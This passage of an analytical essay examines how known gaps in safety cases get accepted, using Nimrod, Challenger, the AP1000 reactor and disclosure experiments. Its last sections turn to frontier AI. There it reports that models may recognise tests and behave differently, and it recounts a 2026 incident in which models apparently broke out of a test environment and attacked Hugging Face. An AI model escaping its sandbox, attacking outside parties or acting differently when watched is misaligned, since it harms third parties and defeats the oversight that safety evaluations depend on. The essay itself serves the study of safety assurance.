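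The new name would not have removed the bias either. Haddon-Cave proposed to define a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", so its author would still know the desired conclusion in advance. He also reported a more useful suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York, that the document should argue that "the risks are controlled" and indicate where somebody still had to act to make them acceptable. The author would then have to report any open hazards for the document to be complete.

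*MASSC Issue 3*, a later military manual, instead calls the document an Air System Safety Case and suggests a top-level claim that the aircraft and its equipment are "acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment". The senior person accountable for operating the aircraft decides what counts as acceptably safe and must confirm that the remaining risk is tolerable given the reward. Every risk therefore has an owner, but that person also has reasons to want the aircraft to fly.

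The reform that lasted changed who checks that judgement. The Ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate defence aviation independently. Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry's procurement and support organisation, counts this among the most significant outcomes of the Review.

### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a clearer case of a known gap that people repeatedly accepted, because NASA's engineers had put their doubts about the booster joints in writing years earlier. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between segments of one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, should have sealed the joint.

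The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the problem with the booster joint to a test in 1977. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed. The second warned that the backup ring could lose contact with the surface it had to seal. The commission found no reply to either memo.

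In November 1980, NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA admitted that above about 40% of the maximum expected pressure, nobody knew whether the backup ring would seal. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, later told the commission that he would have called a joint with that description Criticality 1, the category for parts without a backup. Anyone who read only the classification would have thought the joint safer than the description implied.

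A year later, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the primary rings. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings at all. The damage did not come up at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in the system that tracked such anomalies.

After further tests, Marshall changed the classification to Criticality 1 in December 1982. The Rogers Commission explained that NASA's rules required a waiver before anyone could use a component in this category. The record was now much more accurate, but the shuttle still flew 19 more missions before Challenger's last. As rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Thiokol's stated position was that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Kelly calls a document with this kind of reasoning an "apologetic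 safety case", in which something doesn't quite work as intended but the author explains why that is all right.

In June 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded a backup ring in one of the nozzle joints, which meant the primary ring had failed. In July, this led to a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved or waived the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed such constraints and then waived them. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's finding that Jesse Moore, who headed the final readiness review, did not know about the constraints or the waivers. The readiness reviews produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned either.

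On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster. Company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the calls for a delay, according to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center.

The shuttle had by then flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every launch had carried a 12% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the flight record could barely rule out a risk of one in eight. The burned rings, which a count of lost shuttles leaves out, were much more informative because they showed that the joint was not working as its designers had intended.

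### Normalised deviance

The commission blamed poor communication and management. It concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, began her study by looking for misconduct. She examined in depth three of the most controversial apparent rule violations in the commission's report, including the use of waivers, which members of the commission had taken to be arbitrary. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she says she found that all three were "completely in accordance with NASA rules".

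Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". Engineers see something depart from what the design predicted, analyse it and judge the risk acceptable. Once the shuttle has flown and returned, they compare the next departure with the last one they accepted, not with the original design. After one flight with a burned O-ring, another burned O-ring is within their experience, and a slightly deeper burn seems a small step. Each judgement can look careful on its own, though nobody would have accepted the whole sequence at the start.

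The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem was mainly communication, telling Moore about the constraint would have helped. On Vaughan's account, telling him might have achieved little, because he would also have learned that a responsible manager had waived it according to procedure. Both explanations seem partly right. Moore couldn't have weighed a constraint he hadn't heard of, but the engineers who knew about the rings kept accepting more damage for years.

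Vaughan's account also gives reason to doubt that required procedures would prevent the acceptance of known gaps. NASA accepted the weakness in the shuttle's joint under such procedures, not under a safety case. It had to analyse how each component could fail, keep a list of critical items and follow a formal process for exceptions. The analysis identified the danger, and the exceptions process allowed NASA to accept it. A regime that replaced safety arguments with prescribed tasks would still need a rule for what to do when a task reveals a problem.

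### Fifty-one issues with a nuclear reactor

British nuclear regulators have such a rule. Generic Design Assessment lets ONR and the Environment Agency examine the design of a new type of reactor before anyone builds it in England or Wales, without considering a particular site. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 design completes UK regulatory assessment* notes that the process is voluntary, but the government expects every new reactor project to go through it.

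The American company Westinghouse submitted its AP1000 reactor design for assessment in 2007. On 14 December 2011, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave the design an interim acceptance with 51 unresolved issues attached. ONR would not consider a final acceptance until Westinghouse had resolved all of them (ONR, 2017). ONR had raised 49 of the issues alone and two jointly with the Environment Agency, according to the Environment Agency's *Generic design assessment of Westinghouse Electric Company LLC's AP1000 nuclear power station*. Westinghouse published a resolution plan for each issue.

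The regulators granted the final acceptance in March 2017, after closing all 51 issues. To get it, Westinghouse improved its paperwork and, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, also proposed further modifications to the design.

The gaps caused only part of the delay of more than five years. Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse AP1000 completes GDA process in the UK* explains that Westinghouse paused the assessment after the interim acceptance and resumed it in 2014, after its majority owner, Toshiba, had bought a stake in a company that planned to build reactors in Britain. The pause lasted two and a half years without an accident or a complaint, but all 51 issues were still open when Westinghouse returned.

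Regulators can also raise a problem earlier, as a "regulatory issue", if it could prevent acceptance. The AP1000 had two, one of which concerned its civil engineering methods. Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR reactor also had two. The second required the company to produce an adequate probabilistic safety analysis, an estimate of how likely various accidents are. ONR closed that issue in April 2017, eight months before the regulators expected to decide on the design, according to World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017).

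Less serious gaps do not block acceptance. The regulators record them as "assessment findings", which the future operator has to resolve later, often because the answer depends on the site or on equipment not yet bought. When the Environment Agency accepted the AP1000, it left the findings from its earlier decision in place. So these regulators also accept designs with known gaps, but they first decide which gaps can wait, before anyone depends on the reactor.

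### What makes a recorded gap binding

Four features distinguish the AP1000's issues from the gaps that the Nimrod team and NASA accepted.

| | Nimrod fire hazard | Shuttle launch constraint | AP1000 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to fix it | Unclear, with many hazards needing "further work" | Thiokol and Marshall | Westinghouse, with a published plan for each |
| Deadline | None that any flight depended on | The next launch | Final acceptance of the design |
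| Consequence if still open | The aircraft kept flying | No launch, unless somebody waived it | No final acceptance |
| Who could accept it | The Ministry's own project team | The manager of the booster project | Two outside regulators |

A gap needs an owner because two organisations can each assume the other is responsible for it. BAE recommended further work and handed over its reports, while the customer thought the work was complete.

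The *deadline* works best if it is an event rather than a date. The pump company's waiver was supposed to cover three months, which can pass without anyone noticing. If the waiver covers serial numbers 1 to 200, somebody has to make a decision before pump 201 leaves the factory. Westinghouse could take as long as it liked, because its deadline moved with the approval it wanted.

The *consequence* has to fall on someone who can fix the gap, and the regulator has to be willing to impose it. Imposing it is much easier before a system is in use. The pause delayed Westinghouse, but grounding the Nimrods would have deprived the RAF of aircraft during operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. The National Audit Office (2000) found a similar problem in how the Ministry of Defence accepted new equipment. Only 40% of the equipment the Ministry accepted from contractors fully met operational requirements.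 For the rest, the Ministry often agreed to concessions or attached conditions known as provisos. Pressure from users could lead to concessions, and taking equipment into service early could weaken the Ministry's negotiating position. These shortfalls were not necessarily dangerous, but the same pressures apply to dangerous ones.

The shuttle's launch constraint had a deadline and a severe consequence, but it still failed because the manager responsible for the boosters could lift it himself. The decision to lift a constraint should therefore belong to somebody else. But formal independence isn't enough. QinetiQ was independent of both BAE and the project team, and it approved reports it had not read. The AP1000's regulators, by contrast, assessed Westinghouse's answers to each issue and published their reasons.

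Three cases can't establish which of these features matters most, particularly since a reactor design and an aircraft in service differ in so many other ways. There is also no accident record to show that closing the 51 issues made the AP1000 safer in Britain, because Toshiba abandoned the British project in 2018. The AP1000 case shows only that recorded gaps can delay a decision and lead to design changes. Still, the shuttle case suggests that the other features achieve little when the person who wants to go ahead can also waive the gap.

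The regulators raised the AP1000's 51 issues, whereas most of the methods for recording deficits ask authors to admit their own. If every admission could block approval, an author would have a strong reason to admit nothing. A pump company that had found the hang on its test bench, for example, might leave it out of the log. Letting minor gaps wait reduces the temptation to hide them, but not the temptation to hide major ones.

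A regulator could instead make hiding a gap more expensive than admitting it. Suppose a pump company that declares the dead sensor loses three months of sales while it fixes the software, and one that hides it loses a year of sales if an inspector finds out. Admitting the gap would be cheaper, on average, only if inspectors found more than one in four hidden gaps.

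## How regulators and the public respond to admitted gaps

In that calculation, admitting the dead sensor cost the company a fixed three months of sales. In practice, the loss depends on how harshly the regulator and the hospitals judge the admission, and they could be too harsh or too lenient.

The earlier example of 1,000 invented systems gives a standard for judging these responses. In it, 90% of all the systems were safe, but only about 47% of those with a fatal gap on record were. A reader who is 90% confident that a system is safe and then learns of a fatal gap should therefore lower her confidence to about 47%. If the gap is trivial, like the word processor that might have corrupted a design document, her confidence should hardly change.

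She might react too weakly and stay at 80% because she thinks a company that admits this is probably honest about everything else. Or she might react too strongly and drop to 20%, or mark the pump down as much for the word processor as for the sensor. A company that keeps quiet would then do better than an honest rival with a safer pump.

People can reasonably think better of a company that admits a gap. The pump company's engineers found the hang by unplugging the sensor, which is a reason to trust them more, even though the hang is a reason to trust the pump less. Experiments therefore need to measure trust in the author separately from confidence in the claim.

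### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

The best-known evidence that people react too weakly to disclosures comes from experiments on financial conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), 147 students played either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds, received an adviser's suggestion, and guessed the value. The researchers paid estimators for accuracy but paid many advisers more if the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with such an adviser saw a note in large bold type disclosing this incentive.

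Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| | Coins, conflict hidden | Coins, conflict disclosed | Houses, conflict hidden | Houses, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
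| Average true value | $18.16 | $18.16 | $190,384 | $190,384 |
| Average advice | $20.16 | $24.16 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average estimate | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers gave significantly more inflated advice when they had to disclose the conflict. Estimators who knew about the conflict distrusted the advice more. For the houses, they subtracted about $14,000 more from it, but the advisers had raised it by about $19,000. Estimators earned less with disclosure, and the difference was statistically significant for the houses and just short of significant for the coins.

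*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons for the worse advice. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers aim higher because they expect the listener to discount what they say. The other is moral licensing, in which they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Someone writing a safety case could do either. She might claim one overdose in ten million hours, expecting the regulator to settle for one in a million, or state her claim more boldly because an appendix lists all the limitations.

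Later results are mixed. A direct replication of the house experiment again found that advice was more biased with disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates. In a different experiment, reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Their advisers did not expect a drastic reaction to disclosure and did not think it made deception more acceptable.

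Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias if advisers can gain a reputation or clients can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. The advisers knew the true value lay within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection applies to safety cases. A regulator can punish a manager who deleted test logs, but would struggle to punish an engineer who sincerely believed a recording fault had cut the logs short.

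These experiments are only a rough guide to recorded gaps, because they tested the disclosure of motives. An estimator who learns that her adviser wants a high guess doesn't know how much to subtract. A regulator would learn little from being told that the pump company wants approval, because she already knows it. An entry such as "nobody has tested the pump with a dead flow sensor" is far more useful, because the regulator can ask for the test.

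### When honesty costs trust

Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, tested how people respond when an adviser who gives good advice discloses a conflict of interest. In six experiments with 1,766 participants, the people being advised had enough information to see that the advice was good. The disclosure still made them think worse of the adviser's character and feel more inclined to find another adviser. This effect was smaller when they learned that the conflict came from circumstances outside the adviser's control.

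When the advice went against the adviser's own interests, disclosure had a second effect: it revealed the sacrifice, which increased trust. The overall result depended on which effect was stronger. A company that admits a serious gap in its safety case similarly risks a delay, so it is more likely to gain trust than an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest usually is. But a company could try to earn the same trust by admitting gaps that it knows will not cause a delay.

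Readers may also give a company credit for candour that the law requires. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) suggests that people take a disclosure as a sign that the adviser is trustworthy. In the experiment, people discounted the advice more if the adviser also told them that the law required the disclosure. A regulator who demands a list of gaps knows that the company had no choice, but a patient reading a public summary may not, so the summary should say that the list was required.

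### Raising an objection and answering it

In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, pooled dozens of experiments comparing one-sided messages with messages that mentioned an opposing point. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were slightly more persuasive than those that ignored it, while messages that raised it without refuting it were slightly less persuasive. Both differences were equivalent to correlations below 0.1. In advertisements, an unanswered drawback made no reliable difference to persuasion but made the advertiser seem more credible.

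If this applies to safety cases, a reader's confidence will tend to fall when a gap is left unanswered and rise when it is answered. That rise is reasonable if the answer is good, but the experiments measured how much the message persuaded people, not whether it should have. A confidence argument uses the more persuasive format because it pairs each deficit with a reason to tolerate it. A reader who sees 30 doubts, each followed by reassurance, may end up more confident than if the company had listed none, even if several answers are as weak as "patients are generally responsible".

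Regulators have some protection against this because they can write back when a company answers a doubt badly. People in persuasion experiments usually read a message once and then fill in a questionnaire, and members of the public who read a summary are in much the same position.

### Uncertainty in words and in numbers

The evidence on stated uncertainty is more encouraging for authors who admit gaps. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total. Participants read short texts about figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

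The pooled results below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Effect of stating the uncertainty | As a numerical range | In words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

When given a range, people noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure slightly less, but they did not trust the statisticians less. Vague words reduced trust more. The researchers also tested a range on the BBC News website, where they surveyed 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem a little less certain but had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*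 (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people.

Readers barely responded to how much uncertainty was reported. In the second of four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for some readers, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" for others. These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed, and only small and inconsistent effects on trust. The researchers suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide.

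This would be a serious problem for a safety case. Suppose the pump company admits that its testing is compatible with up to 3 dangerous overdoses in 10,000 hours. A lay reader may react just as she would to 3 in a million, unless the company adds that 3 in 10,000 is 300 times its target. A list of gaps for the public should therefore compare each number with the one the claim requires.

These results may also be too optimistic when applied to a company. Official statisticians have little to gain from a particular unemployment figure, and nobody in the experiments had to rely on it for their safety. Giving a range around a number is a milder admission than disclosing a known way for the software to hang. People can also react in opposite ways even when the average effect is small. In earlier research that van der Bles and colleagues review, some people saw a source that stated a range as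 honest and competent, while others saw it as dishonest and incompetent.

### Readers who assess evidence for a living

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) compares how academic economists and a representative sample of the American public respond to disclosed conflicts of interest. Participants said how much they believed a research finding, were told of a randomly chosen conflict of interest, and then said how this changed their trust. For economic research, trust fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. The percentages depend on how the researchers converted answers such as "somewhat" into numbers, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the levels.

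The economists were more lenient towards their own field. When the author of a study on financial trading had received $1 million in consulting fees from an interested company, economists who study competition between firms reduced their trust by 36%, but financial economists reduced theirs by only 15%. The pattern reversed for a study of a supermarket merger. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers admit bias in others more readily than in close colleagues. Specialists may also know more about how easily such studies can go wrong, which would justify some of the difference. Still, this result should worry regulators who recruit inspectors from the industry being regulated.

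The size of the fee also mattered surprisingly little. The average reduction was 37% for a $10,000 fee and 44% for a $1 million fee. People similarly responded only weakly to wider ranges around unemployment figures. In both studies, they responded more to the existence of a problem than to its size.

Doctors have shown a similar reaction. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, in which doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug when the drug industry, rather than the US government, had funded the trial. They also cite a study of experts who choose important new research for family doctors. Disclosing an author's conflict of interest made the experts between 7% and 16.5% less likely to include the paper. This result is the closest of these to a regulator's decision, because the experts had to accept or reject each paper. Barrios and colleagues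 think it understates the experts' doubts, since people hesitate to punish a powerful colleague. An inspector might also hesitate to refuse a large operator.

Cain thinks disclosure is more likely to help "savvy repeat players", such as managers in government agencies. That seems plausible for a regulator who sees many safety cases and can demand more evidence. But in his experiments, telling estimators the true values in the later rounds did not noticeably reduce their mistakes, although there were only a few such rounds. He also points out that advisers learn from repetition. A company that submits a safety case every year will learn which admissions its regulator lets pass.

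Inspectors need time as well as expertise to review safety cases, and Britain may have had fewer offshore inspectors than Leveson's figures suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) gave a ratio of one inspector to three installations. An American inspector with more than 50 safety cases, each several hundred pages long, would probably have to rely on summaries, much as the public does.

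The power to refuse also has limits. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that operators did not have time to finish all the necessary improvements before the 30 November 1995 deadline for North Sea safety cases, so the regulator accepted many of the cases on the strength of programmes that were still under way. Some of the unfinished work was analysis and some was hardware. This was not necessarily too lenient, because refusing the cases would presumably have shut down many platforms at once, including some that were already fairly safe. But it means that a regulator can understand a gap and still accept it. Whether these acceptances were justified depends on whether the operators did what they had promised.

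### Safety cases the public cannot read

Members of the public can respond to an admitted gap only if they hear about it. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Steinzor (2011) argued against bringing the British offshore system to the United States, partly because its safety cases are confidential. Only company officials, regulators and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives may read a whole case. Hazards, a British magazine on safety at work, quotes her as saying that such "secret plans" have no place in American regulation. She would prefer rules that require the best available fail-safe technology and training for workers in how to use it.

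A company may write more frankly about gaps if its competitors, journalists and the lawyers of injured workers can't read its safety case. If readers punish trivial and serious gaps alike, publishing everything could lead companies to write as little as possible. But secrecy also removes a check on the regulator. If an inspector accepts a weak answer about a gas leak, the workers at risk may never learn that anyone asked about it. The offshore workers who told researchers in 1995 that accepted safety cases made them more confident were largely relying on someone else's reading of those cases.

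Publishing the gaps doesn't require publishing the whole safety case. The AP1000 reactor won acceptance even though its unresolved issues were public. This shows that a public list of gaps need not prevent acceptance, though not that a company would volunteer its own. An offshore regulator could publish each open gap with its owner and deadline, while withholding details that would help a saboteur or a competitor.

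### Why a fair reader can still reward silence

Even readers who react by exactly the right amount may give companies a reason to hide gaps. In the example with 1,000 systems, a search found fatal gaps in 95 of them, of which 50 were unsafe and 45 safe. Suppose that four in five of those companies, 76 in all, leave the gap out, and that safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to be among them. There are now 981 systems with no fatal gap on record, and the chance that one of them is safe is

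(855 + 36) / 981 ≈ 90.8%.

A perfectly calibrated reader therefore gives a silent company about a 91% chance of having a safe system and a company that admits a fatal gap about 47%, even if both found the same gap. She has made no mistake, because she can't tell which silent companies are hiding something. The 905 companies with nothing to hide also lose trust, since she would have given them 94.5% if every company had been honest. Barrios and colleagues describe a similar effect in economics, where only 2% of the economists they surveyed believed that their colleagues disclose conflicts of interest properly, and some of the resulting distrust falls on independent researchers.

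In economic theory, readers can solve this problem by assuming the worst about any company that stays silent. That works if they know the company has the information. Here, most silent companies searched and found nothing, so assuming the worst would be unfair to them. The regulator needs some other way to distinguish them from companies that are withholding what they found, such as inspecting the raw test logs.

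A duty to disclose problems may also lead people to avoid or fix them. In Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014), George Loewenstein, who worked on the coin experiment, argues that doctors will turn down small gifts if they have to declare them, because the gifts aren't worth the embarrassment. Similarly, an engineer who has to describe the endless wait for the flow sensor in a document her regulator will read may decide to fix it first. That would be the best result, although the list of gaps wouldn't show it.

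But Cain warns that people may go out of their way to avoid the conditions that trigger a disclosure. The easiest way to do this in a safety case is not to look for problems. Suppose the pump company thinks there is a 10% chance that a control flow analysis would find an endless loop, and that admitting the loop would delay the launch by 13 weeks. Running the analysis then delays the launch by 1.3 weeks on average, plus the time it takes. If the regulator adds only one week for the entry "nobody has run this analysis", the company will launch sooner on average by skipping it. The regulator could avoid this by making the analysis compulsory, or by making the delay for skipping it longer than the delay the company expects from running it. She could also reduce the 13 weeks by reviewing the rest of the safety case while the company repairs the software.

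Competition might also help. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients. Hospitals do choose between pump makers, but the value of a coin jar is easy to check afterwards, while a hospital could use a pump with a hidden fault for years without a dangerous overdose.

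### An experiment with readers of safety cases

None of the experiments above tested people reading a safety case. A direct test could use the invented infusion pump. Researchers would simulate a large set of pumps, so they would know which were safe and how often each kind of gap occurred in an unsafe one. They would then give safety assessors, engineers and members of the public short safety cases for some of these pumps, and tell them what share of the whole set was safe.

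Readers would see several versions of a safety case for the same faulty pump. One would omit the dead sensor, one would admit it without addressing it, two would admit it and give either a weak or a strong answer, and one would admit only a trivial gap. Each reader would estimate the chance that the pump was safe, rate the company's honesty, and decide whether to approve the pump, refuse it or ask for a particular test. Comparing the estimates with the true share of safe pumps would show whether readers reacted too weakly, too strongly or about right. Letting only some of the assessors ask for tests would show how much being able to do so improves their decisions.

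The researchers would need about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of verbal uncertainty on trust in a figure, and about 700 per group for an effect as small as that of a numerical range. Lay readers would be easy to recruit in those numbers. Few regulators could spare 700 assessors per group, but having each assessor read several safety cases would reduce the number needed considerably.

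A second stage could test the incentive. Other participants would play the pump companies, earn money for each approval, and decide whether to search for faults and whether to record any they found. The researchers could then make the assessors stricter and count how many gaps the companies stopped reporting and how many they stopped looking for.

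## Recorded gaps in safety cases for frontier AI

Like the pump companies in that experiment, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) already decide whether to search for faults, whether to record them and usually whether to go ahead anyway. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do it. By late 2026, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and Anthropic was publishing long risk reports built from numbered claims, so there is now some evidence of what developers do after admitting a gap.

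### Why Leveson's objection is stronger here

Pump makers submit their safety cases to FDA and reactor designers submit theirs to ONR, but frontier AI developers mostly review their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. When OpenAI proposed international safety standards in September 2026, it said they were not meant to create licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Leveson feared that reviewers would adopt the author's point of view, and here most of the reviewers with any power work for the same company as the author and are waiting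 for the same launch.

The hazards are also less familiar. The developers in Hawkins's insulin pump example could have noticed that electric shock was missing from their list of hazards by comparing it with an older one. Nobody has an adequate older list for a model that can do things no earlier model could. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees trying out a model trained for very long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

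Unlike an infusion pump, a language model can also distort the evidence, because it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Few outsiders can check a frontier developer's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a company building a frontier model into its own product would benefit from a safety case for the model, but that developers do not currently supply one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that the safety cases available to the public have significant limitations by the standards of established safety engineering.

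### Tests that even a dangerous model fails

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case template for cyberattacks. The template uses an "inability argument", that a model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the skill. Much of the evidence consists of tasks the model has failed.

They regard writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, and they describe one way confirmation bias could affect the evidence. A developer can't test a model on a real attack, so it uses proxy tasks, and it may choose ones less likely to reveal the dangerous ability. Their checklist gives the example of a hypothetical developer who notices that its proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

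Making a safety test easier can make failure on it better evidence of safety, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a harmless model fails the difficult task 98% of the time, and a dangerous one fails it 80% of the time because the task is much harder than anything an attacker would need. On the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, a failure scores (0.98 − 0.80) / (0.98 + 0.80), or about 0.10, so it provides almost no evidence of safety. If a harmless model fails an easier task 90% of the time and a dangerous one fails it only 10% of the time, a failure scores 0.80.

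The easier task is far more informative, but it raises the share of harmless models that look dangerous from 2% to 10%. A developer who is sure that its model is harmless will see the extra false alarms as a nuisance and may sincerely prefer the difficult task. An outsider who reads only that the model failed the task cannot notice the problem.

Frontier AI developers also have no agreed amount of testing to meet, so each has to decide for itself when it has done enough. Barrett and colleagues contrast frontier AI with cars and aircraft software, where standards indicate how much rigour a given level of risk requires.

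### What happens to a doubt that nobody can settle

Barrett and colleagues propose finding defeaters in three rounds. The team writing the case, which should include people from different professions, first attacks its own argument in regular sessions. Colleagues from elsewhere in the company then look for further defeaters, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or organisations that test models. The team revises the case after each round. Like SCSC, Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial. However, reviewers won't correct much bias if they see only the documents that the team chooses to share.

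Under Assurance 2.0, the claim that the system is safe is unsupported if a defeater survives investigation or the investigation is inconclusive. The developer may accept the defeater as a residual doubt only if it is minor. If a doubt is significant and the developer cannot remove or reduce it, the safety case has failed.

Even a minor doubt can be hard to assess. For new kinds of cyberattack, the template relies on the developer's commitment to detect them after release and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring that notices every such attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about this claim would quite likely remain, because attackers sometimes exploit weaknesses unnoticed for a long time. If the developer treats slow detection as a residual doubt, it must estimate the harm from a kind of attack that nobody has seen, but the template relied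 on monitoring because nobody could assess such attacks in advance.

Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If a full case had 70 such components, the same confidence in each would give only about 61% confidence in the whole. The calculation treats the components as independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support could justify higher confidence.

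Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate probabilities for the template's defeaters by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulate a panel of 50 experts. The panel gave a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage developers from shutting a model down, and between 62% and 73% for six other defeaters. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this mainly shows that the model is consistent, because 50 copies of one model can share the same mistake. They expected that further work on a real case would deal with most of these defeaters.

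### What follows from "Acknowledged, unresolved"

The 2026 paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues focuses on the decision-maker. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but that it is weaker evidence of this when a company is in a hurry and AI writes many of the documents. They therefore propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement claiming that she understands enough to make this particular decision. Tests would support that claim by checking whether she can explain the case, predict what would happen, challenge the reasoning and revise it. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters.

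The worked example is a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. Its table of defeaters gives each one a status, such as "Acknowledged, unresolved", and a severity. This is more useful than a plain list because it helps a busy executive tell serious gaps from minor ones.

But she can't tell from either label what she may do next. Under the rules in the 2025 paper, a high-severity entry is an unresolved defeater that leaves the claim it attacks unsupported and is too serious to accept as a residual doubt. She should not approve the system until somebody resolves the defeater or changes the system so that it no longer matters.

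"Acknowledged" could easily come to mean "accepted", as the status of the dead sensor did in the pump company's hazard log. Whoever assigns the severity also has a lot of power, because lowering an entry from high to low turns a reason to stop into a doubt that an executive may accept. The Nimrod team did much the same when it rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". The table would constrain the company more if each entry also listed the decision it blocked and the person outside the project who could change its severity.

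Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that applying their method changed the design of the fictional system as well as the argument for it. They have not yet tried the tests of understanding on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether an executive who passes them will take a high-severity entry more seriously.

### A gap that staff reported before the accident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said nobody added protections. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in a story that DT Next published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned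 It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security reports seriously.

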